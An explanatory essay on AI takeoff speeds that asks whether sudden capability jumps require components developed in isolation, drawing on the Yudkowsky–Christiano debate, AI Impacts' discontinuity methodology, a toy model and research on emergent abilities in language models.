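# Do sudden jumps in AI capability require components developed in isolation?

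## What counts as a discontinuous jump in AI capability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as playing chess, proving theorems or writing software. The best-known systems today are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and then from practice on set tasks. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. The word "frontier" describes both the best systems at a given time and their developers. Several of these developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work people can do.

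Researchers disagree about how AI will reach roughly human-level ability and what will happen afterwards. The period in which AI goes from that level to far beyond it is called takeoff. Some researchers expect progress to continue much as it has, perhaps faster each year, with each new system somewhat better than the last. Others expect at least one sudden leap, in which a system far more capable than its predecessors appears with little warning. One account attributes such a leap to a "missing gear", a possibly small part without which an otherwise finished system performs far worse. Somebody develops this part elsewhere while the rest of the system improves, and the leap comes when the two are combined. Whether a leap requires separate development depends partly on what counts as a leap.

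The dispute dates to a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, recounts their positions. Hanson thought AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors adding to one another's work over decades and no single moment at which it happened. Yudkowsky expected the decisive stretch to last between a few hours and a few years. On 24 February 2018, in *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a continuous acceleration across the whole economy rather than a breakthrough within a small group (Christiano, 2018). That year AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a jump near AGI in *Likelihood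 of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The group found none of them convincing but called the question open. Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay on 14 September 2021 and then debated him directly; MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, renewed the case for a sudden takeoff, this time from a kind of AI that nobody has yet built rather than from larger language models.

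### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts says that a discontinuity occurs when one technological advance pushes a measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. "Jump" and "discontinuity" mean the same thing here.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed in the meantime, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a trend that rises in a straight line the calculation is

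D = (y₁ − y₀) / r − t

where y₀ and y₁ are the old and new values, r is the earlier gain per year and t is the number of years between them. Because of the subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress at once has not jumped at all. It has only caught up.

AI Impacts describes a jump of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least a hundred years as large. It also calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make a departure from it surprising. These classifications take judgement, because someone has to decide what the earlier trend was. If the measure in the worked example had been growing by a third of one per cent a year, instead of by a fixed two units, the same leap to 800 would equal about 81 years of progress. AI Impacts tends to choose an exponential curve in ambiguous cases. It accepts that a new,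 faster trend has begun only after a second unusually fast step.

Estimates of a jump's size can be imprecise, as computer chess shows. AI Impacts used chess as its illustration in its 2018 discussion, reporting that the best program's rating rose in 2007 by a bit over five years of earlier progress. The ratings came from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' later *Historic trends in chess AI* used the same record but put the jump at four years and dated it to 2008. It found that the association had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a much better 2.4 GHz one at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook its predecessor. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped at around that time, but by less, so the jump came partly from the better program and partly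 from the better computer. Both estimates fall short of the ten-year mark.

The ten-year threshold suits slow technologies better than it suits AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on which the frontier has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. A ten-year jump would therefore mean a model 140 points above the trend. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 at the start of that period, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 fourteen months later. On a trend this steep, a single advance worth two or three years would be extraordinary, and its consequences could be larger than those of a fifty-year jump in the strength of fishing hooks.

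### The choice of measure

A single invention affects many measures. For a new cotton gin, AI Impacts lists measures including the cotton a worker can clean in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, the number of injuries and the price of cotton. An advance can raise one of these far above its trend while barely changing the others.

The same thing happens with AI models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) made up of small games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, has a standard harness, the software around a model that manages its context, tools and repeated attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% under this harness. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% under the same harness, according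 to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On this benchmark alone, the change would look like an eightfold leap between two successive models. But on the combined index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored 53 points, six more than Sol and level with a model from Anthropic.

Both results are real. An index averages many skills, so a large gain in one raises it only slightly, while an advance that improved nearly all of them would raise it much more. A combined index is the better guide to whether AI has jumped towards AGI, because AGI is about general ability, but it can hide a leap in one very important skill.

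Even on a single benchmark, the size of a jump can depend on the harness, the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW pointed out that many press reports, including its own, had compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from another harness. Readers of those reports would have credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the harness.

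Economic value is another measure, and it does not always jump when technical measures do. Nuclear weapons jumped in explosive power per unit of mass, but AI Impacts doubts that they jumped in cost-effectiveness, because they were also very expensive. Conversely, steady progress can look like a jump to people who watch only its effects. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

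AI Impacts doesn't count something as a discontinuity just because it is the first of its kind. When a manufacturer sells the first scooter of a new brand, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one, and with no earlier progress to compare against, the calculated jump is infinite. Every new product has a first unit, so counting these cases would make jumps universal and uninteresting. The first AGI will also be the first of its kind, so that alone won't make it a discontinuity. AI Impacts suggests looking instead at a broader measure with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, which would depart from its trend if the first AGI abruptly transformed the economy. The results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to the scooter case, because the benchmark dates only from March 2026 and the record before Astra is too short to give a trend worth extrapolating.

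### Jumps, steep growth and a developer's lead

Growth that is very fast but continuous is often mistaken for a jump. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is only a little higher than the point a millimetre away. His example is a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within a year after that. No step in the forecast needs to be a jump. AI Impacts makes a similar point about AI that helps to improve AI. Each round of improvement would go a little faster than the last, which is not strictly a discontinuity, though it might feel like one from outside.

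A change in the rate of progress also differs from a jump. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But no single model scored years ahead of the trend.

One developer pulling ahead of the rest can also be mistaken for a jump. Steep growth may be enough to give a developer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, though AI Impacts says this arguably requires a large discontinuity. Suppose every developer moves along the same line at 14 points a year and one is six months ahead. Its lead is 7 points. If the pace rises smoothly to 140 points a year for everyone, the same six-month lead becomes 70 points without any jump. The whole field can also jump together, with no leader, if a developer publishes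 a powerful method and its rivals adopt it within weeks.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff measures economic growth rather than jumps in capability. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and over a complete eight-year interval before the first two-year one. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, by Astral Codex Ten's figure, which means it grows under 3% a year. If the test holds, the world will go through several years of growth unlike anything in modern history before growth becomes even faster, and people will have had time to notice.

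Daniel Kokotajlo, then working with AI Impacts, checked the rule against estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found a clear case between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. By this test, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff.

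Christiano's test compares growth rates of world output, a very broad measure, and does not measure single advances or departures from trend. Suppose that world output grows by 3% a year, then by 10% the next year, 30% the year after, and 100% the year after that. In the four years before the last one, output grows by about 52% in total, so it doubles in one year without first doubling over four. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's standard, even though nothing in the sequence has to be a jump. Conversely, a laboratory could make an advance worth twenty years of progress in mathematics while world output barely changed, and the test could still indicate a slow takeoff.

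Economic output also lags behind AI capability. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected to the test on the grounds that regulators and slow adoption would keep very capable AI out of the economic figures. He expected world output to stay on trend until a sufficiently powerful AI ended the world. His objection to the test can hold even if that forecast is wrong. Christiano's test is useful for judging how much warning society would get, which is what he cared about, but it cannot show whether a new component caused a sudden gain in capability.

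### Parts, whole systems and what it means to join them

A component is a separable part of an AI system or of its training, meaning an architecture (the basic design of the network), a training method, a memory, or an interface through which the model uses tools. A system is mature if developers have already spent years improving its other components and have scaled them up. Integration means joining a component to a system and adjusting both until they work together, which can take time. Isolated development means bringing a component to a high standard while the leading systems do not use it, whether or not the work is secret. For example, a university group that refines a new kind of memory on small models and publishes every result is developing it in isolation as long as no frontier model uses it.

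A leading system may lack a component because nobody has discovered it, in which case the first working version may be crude and need improvement. Or the component may already exist and work, but nobody has used it in this setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a case of the second kind. Puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, OpenAI's engineers left the model unchanged but switched on two existing features, one that retains its reasoning and one that condenses long conversations. The scores tripled, and Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, but it fits what ARC Prize later measured with Astra under the two harnesses.

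Or somebody may be improving the component out of sight of frontier developers, so that it already works well when a system is ready to use it. Only this case is isolated development. It differs from an unused feature because the component keeps improving before it is adopted, whereas the two settings at OpenAI only needed someone to turn them on. In all of these cases, frontier developers will probably be using a workaround, an inferior substitute that does part of the missing component's job. The better the workaround, the less the real component adds when it arrives.

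## Why would a jump need a component built separately?

If developers always have a decent workaround, and replace it as soon as something slightly better turns up, no component can add much on the day it arrives. The argument that a jump needs isolated development starts from this point. In full, it goes as follows:

1. Developers compete to build useful systems, so they adopt any component that makes their systems more useful.
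2. Components usually start out crude and improve as people work on them.
3. Developers therefore adopt a component as soon as a crude version beats the workaround, and their systems get slightly better.
4. From then on the component improves inside the leading systems, a little at a time, and progress is gradual.
5. A jump can happen only if a component is already good when it first enters a leading system, and if the rest of that system is mature enough to make use of it.
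6. A component can become good without entering a leading system only if somebody develops it in isolation. So a jump needs isolated development.

The final claim is too strong. Some components may have no crude version and work well as soon as somebody discovers them. Others may start out crude but improve within weeks once a developer gives them enough computing power. The earlier claims are more plausible, but Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about them too, mainly about whether a crude version of something important is worth having.

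### Is a slightly worse AI nearly as useful?

Christiano relied on two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one. The second is that this slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, if people can build something cool this year, they could probably have built a slightly less cool version last year, and that would still have been pretty cool.

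Christiano also gave a financial reason to expect the worse version to appear. Suppose a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world. Somebody would almost certainly have thought it worthwhile to spend half that sum six months earlier on an AI able to transform the world, because it would have brought six months of enormous profits. This reasoning assumes that a smaller budget buys a somewhat weaker AI rather than a useless one.

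Yudkowsky did not accept that. In Yudkowsky and Christiano he allowed that a worse AI would come first in some sense, but he thought it might not matter, because it might never produce the exciting result that persuades a board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. He also argued that AIs with similar technology need not perform similarly. An earlier AI might contain 19 of the 20 critical insights in a later one without having 95% of its intelligence. By his account AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He added that no earlier company had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value, and that no forerunner of Bitcoin had most of its ideas and a tenth of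 its transactions.

The two business examples are weak evidence about technology. Shoppers and traders gather where others already are, so a company slightly better than its rivals can end up with nearly all the business. The aeroplane is a better example, because a machine that cannot quite take off is of little use as transport.

Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much technology the decisive system would share with its predecessors, but that earlier systems would be able to do practically the same things, because developers aim for usefulness. If the ability to solve problems of any kind is extremely valuable, designers will give up speed or spend more money to get a weak form of it early instead of waiting for a good one. Yudkowsky's point about the 19 insights is correct, but it does not defeat Christiano's argument, which depends on developers finding some use for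 a system with 19.

Christiano said that a discontinuity depends mainly on whether somebody builds the first version of a thing before or after it would be "a really really big deal". He expected the first version to come somewhat before, after which people would improve it and it would gradually matter more. Later in his exchange with Yudkowsky, he applied the same reasoning to aeroplanes. He said the Wright Flyer had to get much better before it was important, and that flying became more like an industry as that happened. He thought this was closely connected with why so few people had been working on flight.

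Yudkowsky compared a missing component to batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network within a steady range during training. Some AI systems start working only after their builders learn about it. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but denied that it happens to the best systems, because their builders have already made the easy improvements. A project can go from useless to ordinary overnight without advancing the state of the art.

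Christiano did allow for one way the frontier itself could jump. A newcomer may be improving faster than the leaders, and the size of the jump depends on when it enters the competition. If people start using the newcomer's system while it is still slightly worse than the leading one, it will overtake smoothly, but if they start only when it is far ahead, they will see a leap. Christiano thought smooth overtaking was more likely.

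He gave an economic reason. He said he would be surprised if research spending produced something worth far more than it cost, although a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen for its success. A component that could make the best AI systems several times more useful would be worth an enormous amount, so he would expect people to be working on it already.

Yudkowsky thought that investors and developers were much less thorough. He thought somebody could spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before anybody else had spent $100 million on it, even if the industry was spending far more on other kinds of AI. He gave AlphaGo as a precedent. Other companies were investing billions in better software at the time, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips was trying to build a similar system. He thought that many important technologies had started as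 odd prototypes off to one side of a big field, which is a form of isolated development.

The claim that developers adopt crude components early is strongest for components they know about and can test cheaply. It is weaker for components that nobody at the frontier is testing, or that developers tried and rejected because the early version was no better than what they had.

### A small last part and a large one

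Yudkowsky sketched a mind with perception that it can also use to imagine things, a library of concepts, a memory for events and a memory for skills. He supposed that chimpanzees have all of these and that a single addition gives a human. The addition is some reflection, which he elsewhere described as the brain modelling or controlling itself. Unlike a human, an AI built this way could become 100 times larger if its builders used 100 times as many graphics processors, and some of its thoughts could run 10,000 times faster. It would have more brainpower than its designers had put into designing it, so it could design a smarter successor. Yudkowsky offered this as a concrete example and thought that something simpler might be enough.

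Reflection would not help a system much if it could not perceive or remember anything. The leap in Yudkowsky's sketch comes mostly from the other parts, which were ready before reflection was added. Reflection works when somebody adds it, and the extra processors make the result far more powerful. The sketch therefore has a mature system and a late component, but it does not require anybody to have spent years perfecting that component in isolation.

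According to the missing-gear argument, as described on the wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence*, the last piece of an AGI could be small, involve no great conceptual breakthrough and still cause a discontinuity. Yudkowsky observed that removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can cut its performance by much more than 2%. His example was feral children, who grow up without the knowledge that other people pass on. But he thought this kind of shallow knowledge would not take long to redevelop, compared with something like the secrets of how the brain computes.

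Several related arguments often go by the same name. The most general is about payoff thresholds and assumes nothing about what the last piece is. An AI with an IQ of 30 might be useless for AI research, while one with an IQ of 35 could automate some part of it, and the first project to reach 35 would pull away from the others. In another version, several projects have equally capable AIs, but only one realises that its AI can speed up a certain part of research. The narrowest version holds that understanding arrives more or less all at once.

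Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, argued that small design changes might be enough for a jump. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have had much the same architecture as a typical professor's, and it could not have contained separate improvements to many modules. A similar gain in AI might therefore take only a few design tweaks, which a fairly small project could find first by being a little luckier or more talented than the rest.

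None of these related arguments depends on a component refined in isolation. Ordinary improvement can carry an AI past a payoff threshold, and a project can discover a new use for its AI without adding a component. Design tweaks may take a long time to find, but they do not need years of refinement afterwards.

People in this debate call the alternative to a missing gear a secret sauce. *Secret sauce for intelligence* describes the last piece in this case as a big breakthrough rather than a minor design change. Those who hold this view think that progress is lumpy and that intelligence is simple enough to understand. Their opponents doubt that intelligence is a single technology, like a car, and think it may be more like a city, a collection of many separate things. Yudkowsky has said that intelligence is mostly a matter of deep insights, which suggests a big breakthrough. But he has also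 written that a lead of only seven days could grow into a decisive technological gulf, and seven days is too short for one project to make a great discovery that the others lacked.

How plausible isolated development is depends partly on the size of the last component. A small one leaves little for a separate team to work on for years. If it is simple, it is more likely to work soon after somebody thinks of it, and rivals are more likely to think of it too. A big breakthrough will often start as a poor prototype with plenty of room for improvement, so it could mature elsewhere. But developers could adopt it in its crude form, so the component most likely to need separate development also has the most chances to enter the leading systems early.

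It is also hard to explain why the rest of the machine would exist before the missing gear. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution cannot literally have had a missing gear, because nothing would have built the rest of the machine without it. Each of our ancestors had to survive with the parts it had. Engineers can build a machine around a part that does not exist yet, but they seldom have a reason to. More likely, the other parts matured because they were useful for something else.

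The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project is building a computer model of the main disagreements about risk from advanced AI, and the model includes both kinds of last piece. It links questions so that the answer to one changes the likely answers to others. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the project asks whether the first high-level machine intelligence, its term for an AI at about the level of AGI, will arrive in a jump even without self-improvement. It then asks whether hardware or software will be ready last. If the answer is software, the next question is whether the last step will act as a missing gear that puts the rest of the system in place. If not, the next question is how many breakthroughs remain.

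The project's example of a likely missing gear is whole brain emulation, in which engineers copy the structure of a brain into a computer and run the copy. Getting 99% of the way to an emulation presumably gives far less than 99% of its capabilities. The other components can mature without the last one, because microscopes, models of nerve cells and fast computers all have other uses, and people will keep improving them whether or not anybody can emulate a brain.

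For cases without a missing gear, the project assumes that the remaining breakthroughs are all about the same size, so the fewer there are, the more of the remaining distance each one covers. The project counts three major paradigms so far, namely knowledge engineering (writing down what experts know), deep search (looking many steps ahead) and deep learning (training large neural networks). It also counts perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. "Few" remaining breakthroughs would mean zero to two new paradigms and zero to nine smaller breakthroughs.

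The project also cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who named four areas that still needed conceptual breakthroughs: language or common sense, cumulative learning, discovering hierarchy, and managing mental activity. The last is close to the reflection in Yudkowsky's sketch. If all four breakthroughs were equally large, each would cover a quarter of the remaining distance. The effect of a missing gear, however, depends on how much of the machine needs it to work. The project says that each of Russell's breakthroughs might be a series of smaller ones, which would spread the gains out.

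### A toy model

The following model uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate the disagreement.

Let A be the quality of everything in a system except one part, and let A double every year. Developers do not yet have the right component for that part, so they use a workaround of quality W. The workaround also improves but stays three doublings behind, so W is always one eighth of A. The system is only as good as its weaker side, so its output is the smaller of A and the quality of the part in use. While developers use the workaround, output equals W and doubles every year, so one doubling is one year of normal progress.

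Suppose A has reached 1,024 and W has reached 128 when the real component arrives with quality q. Developers will use whichever part is better.

- If q is 1,024, output goes from 128 to 1,024. This is an eightfold gain, or three doublings, so the jump is three years.
- If q is 256, output doubles and the jump is one year.
- If q is 100, the component is worse than the workaround. Developers leave it alone and nothing jumps.

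As long as q is greater than W, the size of the jump in years is

J = log₂(min(A, q) / W)

The largest possible jump is the gap in quality between the workaround and the rest of the system. Even if the new component arrives with a quality of 4,096, output rises only to 1,024, because the rest of the system then limits it. AI Impacts found that jumps of more than about ten years are rare in technology. For a ten-year jump in this model, the workaround would have to be ten doublings behind, at 1 while the rest of the system was at 1,024.

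When developers adopt a component can by itself determine whether there is a jump. Suppose the new component is as good as the workaround in year 0 and becomes four times better every year. Developers could adopt it at once, or they could adopt it in year 3, after it has improved at the same rate outside the leading systems.

| Year | Rest of the system (A) | Workaround (W) | New component (q) | Output with early adoption | Output with adoption in year 3 |
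|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 256 | 512 | 512 | 256 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 512 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1,024, then 8,192 |

Both systems end up at 8,192. With early adoption, output rises fourfold every year, twice the old pace, with no sudden step. With late adoption, output stays on the old trend for three years and then rises eightfold at once. People watching the late adopter would have far less warning, although the component develops identically in both cases. The early-adoption column corresponds to Christiano's bet on smooth overtaking, and the year-3 column corresponds to Yudkowsky's separately built prototype.

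Developers may have good reasons not to switch immediately. A new component usually requires adjusting other parts of the system, and a small gain may not be worth the trouble. If a developer switches only when a component can double its output, the component will stay out of the system until q is twice W, and adoption will then produce a jump of one year. A three-year jump would require developers to reject every gain smaller than eightfold.

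All of this assumes that a system is only as good as its weaker side. If each side can partly make up for the other, output could instead be the square root of the product of A and the quality of the part in use. With the workaround, output is then √(1,024 × 128), or about 362. With a component of quality 1,024, it is 1,024, which is about 2.8 times as high, and the jump shrinks from three years to one and a half.

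Under this rule the size of the jump in years is half of log₂(q / W), which does not depend on A. A mature system would still perform better than an immature one, but the component would multiply the output of both by the same factor. A ten-year jump would require twenty doublings, so the component would have to be about a million times better than the workaround.

The same calculation applies to Yudkowsky's example of the 20 insights. Suppose a system has 20 equally important parts, of which 19 are finished and the last is a workaround one eighth as good as the finished part would be. If performance is the average of the parts, the system is already at about 96% of its full level, and finishing the last part would be worth about three weeks of progress. If performance is the geometric mean, which extends the square-root rule to 20 parts, the system is at 90%, and finishing the part would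 be worth about eight weeks. If performance depends on the weakest part, the system is at 12.5%, and finishing the part would be worth about three years. Christiano and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on how good every part is and still disagree about whether the system was about to jump, if they assumed different rules for combining the parts.

The weakest-part rule gives the biggest jumps, but it also gives developers the least reason to build a mature system. When A is 1,024 and W is 128, the rest of the system is eight times better than it needs to be. Each year's work on A has added nothing to output, and a sensible developer would have moved the researchers working on it to the weak part long ago. Under the square-root rule, doubling A still raises output by about 41%, so developers have a good reason to keep improving it, but the final jump is smaller. A mature system that lacks one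 part is therefore easiest to explain if developers don't know which part is holding them back, if the other parts are useful elsewhere, or if those parts improve by themselves as computers get cheaper.

### What has to be true at once

In the model, a large jump happens only if the rest of the system is mature, the workaround is poor, and the component is good when it arrives.

If the rest of the system is immature, even a perfect component will not improve it much. Suppose the workaround is at 128 as before, but the rest of the system is only at 160. A perfect component then raises output by a quarter, or about four months of progress. Further gains will appear only as the rest improves, and they will look like ordinary progress. People can therefore invent a component early without causing a jump, even if it later turns out to be essential.

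A good workaround also prevents a jump, and technologies usually have one. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player. Its makers can copy it onto many machines at once, but on each machine it replaces a player that is only slightly worse, so there is no jump. People can also fill in for parts that a machine lacks. AI Impacts discusses a self-driving car that has to cope with every circumstance before it may drive alone. By then it might be far better than a human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would improve suddenly when such cars became common. But AI Impacts objects that new technology can usually work alongside people, with some loss of efficiency, so it does not have to replace them all at once. If a driver takes over in bad weather, the car's skill at noticing bicycles can improve safety years earlier.

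Yudkowsky's description of modern AI can also be read as a description of a workaround. He thought that neural networks memorise shallow patterns from huge collections of data, so they do well where data are plentiful but don't generalise much further. If he was right, the workaround does poorly where data are scarce, and a deeper method would bring a large gain only there. He said that the decisive technology might not produce a big jump on existing tasks at first, but might instead generalise to less popular tasks and improve on them much faster with scale. Researchers who tested it only on familiar benchmarks could take it for a minor advance.

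Isolated development is one way for the component to be good by the time leading systems adopt it, and it can happen without anybody planning it. In the model, a component of quality 100 stays outside the leading systems because the workaround is at 128. Christiano made a similar claim in 2018 about AI that could learn on its own and eventually reach any level of capability. He believed that researchers could already build such systems but did not because the systems would be very slow and the ability was not important to performance. If a component like that improves faster than the workaround, the size of the jump depends on how long frontier developers take to notice that the component is now better.

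A component may also be complete as soon as somebody discovers it. AI Impacts mentions the possibility that the precursors to AGI would have no practical use, much as half a word processor is not useful. Reflection in Yudkowsky's sketch seems to be such a component. Its quality goes from nothing to 1,024 with no useful stage in between, so nobody could have adopted it earlier. Since frontier developers could discover it themselves and use it the same week, the jump would not need a separate team.

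The remaining possibility is an overhang, in which a developer already has the computing power to scale up a crude component immediately. Suppose a component has a quality of 100 in a small test, and its quality doubles each time a developer gives it four times as much computing power. Reaching 1,024 would take a little over three doublings, or about 100 times the computing power of the test. A developer with that much to spare could go from an unimpressive experiment to a three-year jump in the time it takes to train one large model, without anyone having spent years perfecting the component.

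## Can scaling, thresholds or self-improvement cause a jump without a new component?

The simplest way to make an AI system more capable without adding a new component is to train a larger version of the same model. If some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, size alone could cause a jump, and nobody would have to develop a component in isolation.

### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases that looked like this. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They measured size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across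 several tenfold increases in compute. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at about 10²³. On a set of 57 exams in subjects such as history and law, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

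One of these cases shows that people can mistake a lack of scale for a missing component. Even with 175 billion parameters, its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of what a word means in a particular sentence. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later scaled up PaLM, which reads in one direction like GPT-3, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and its score rose well above chance without any such change to the architecture.

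Some techniques also work only in models above a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters. One way of training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got similar results from smaller models of a different design, however. A component can be useless to every existing system and become useful once somebody builds a larger one. Developers would then adopt it late, and might see a jump when they did, even if nobody had improved it.

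The jumps in these cases look sudden on charts marked in factors of ten. In a 2023 forecast described in Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected the compute used for the largest models, adjusted for better software, to grow about tenfold a year for a while. At that pace, an ability that is absent at 10²² operations and strong at 10²³ would take about a year to develop. Developers who trained models of intermediate size during that year would see the ability partly formed, unless the change happens at a single size.

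### How scoring can turn a slope into a cliff

Wei and colleagues warned that some of the suddenness might come from the scoring, since a test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer hides partial progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring was the main cause. A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If it gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability pᴸ. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the errors are not independent, but their formula still gave curves like the published ones.

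Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake spoils the result. A developer trains seven models of increasing size, and the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, halves from each model to the next. Each model's chance of getting a single step right is then the square root of the previous model's.

| Model | Chance of getting one step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
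|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 71% | 7.1 | 3% |
| 4 | 84% | 8.4 | 18% |
| 5 | 92% | 9.2 | 42% |
| 6 | 96% | 9.6 | 65% |
| 7 | 98% | 9.8 | 81% |

Accuracy on single steps rises fastest at the start, when the chance of finishing the task is still close to zero. The second model completes only about one such task in a thousand, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 100. Someone who saw only the first two scores would conclude that the ability was absent, though they could have predicted the rest of the table by counting correct steps.

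Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers four or five digits long. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would need to change to correct them, the improvement was smooth. Adding more test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of them occurred under two all-or-nothing scores. By choosing an all-or-nothing score, they produced sudden "abilities" in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any.

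An all-or-nothing score can still be the right one for some purposes. If a company can use an AI only when it completes a job unaided, the AI's value to that company stays near zero and then climbs steeply. But in the table the climb takes several models, and anyone who checks individual steps can see it coming. People can also use the system before it can work alone. The fourth model gets 8.4 of ten steps right, so a person who corrects its mistakes may already save time.

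### What later research has found

The choice of score does not explain every sudden jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that emergent abilities disappear under a different score, noting that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the LaMDA models on three tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues, who found that certain abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains under a continuous score.

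Chance can also make progress look like a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many models on addition with different random seeds, which set each model's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums and one that mostly could not. A developer who trains only one model at each size might get a model from the weaker group, then a larger one from the stronger group, and see a jump. Another developer using the same method might see steady improvement.

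*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that jumps can be truly sudden. The team studied Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. The team tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct next token, a continuous score. This probability stayed very small and then shot up between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed, and larger models made it earlier on average.

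Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model predicts the next one. They took attention patterns from a copy of the model saved just after the jump and inserted up to 16 of them into a copy saved just before it. The earlier copy then recovered most of the later one's performance. The rest of the network could already use the patterns, so they were a small-scale example of a missing component. Ordinary training produced this component inside the model, and nobody built it separately.

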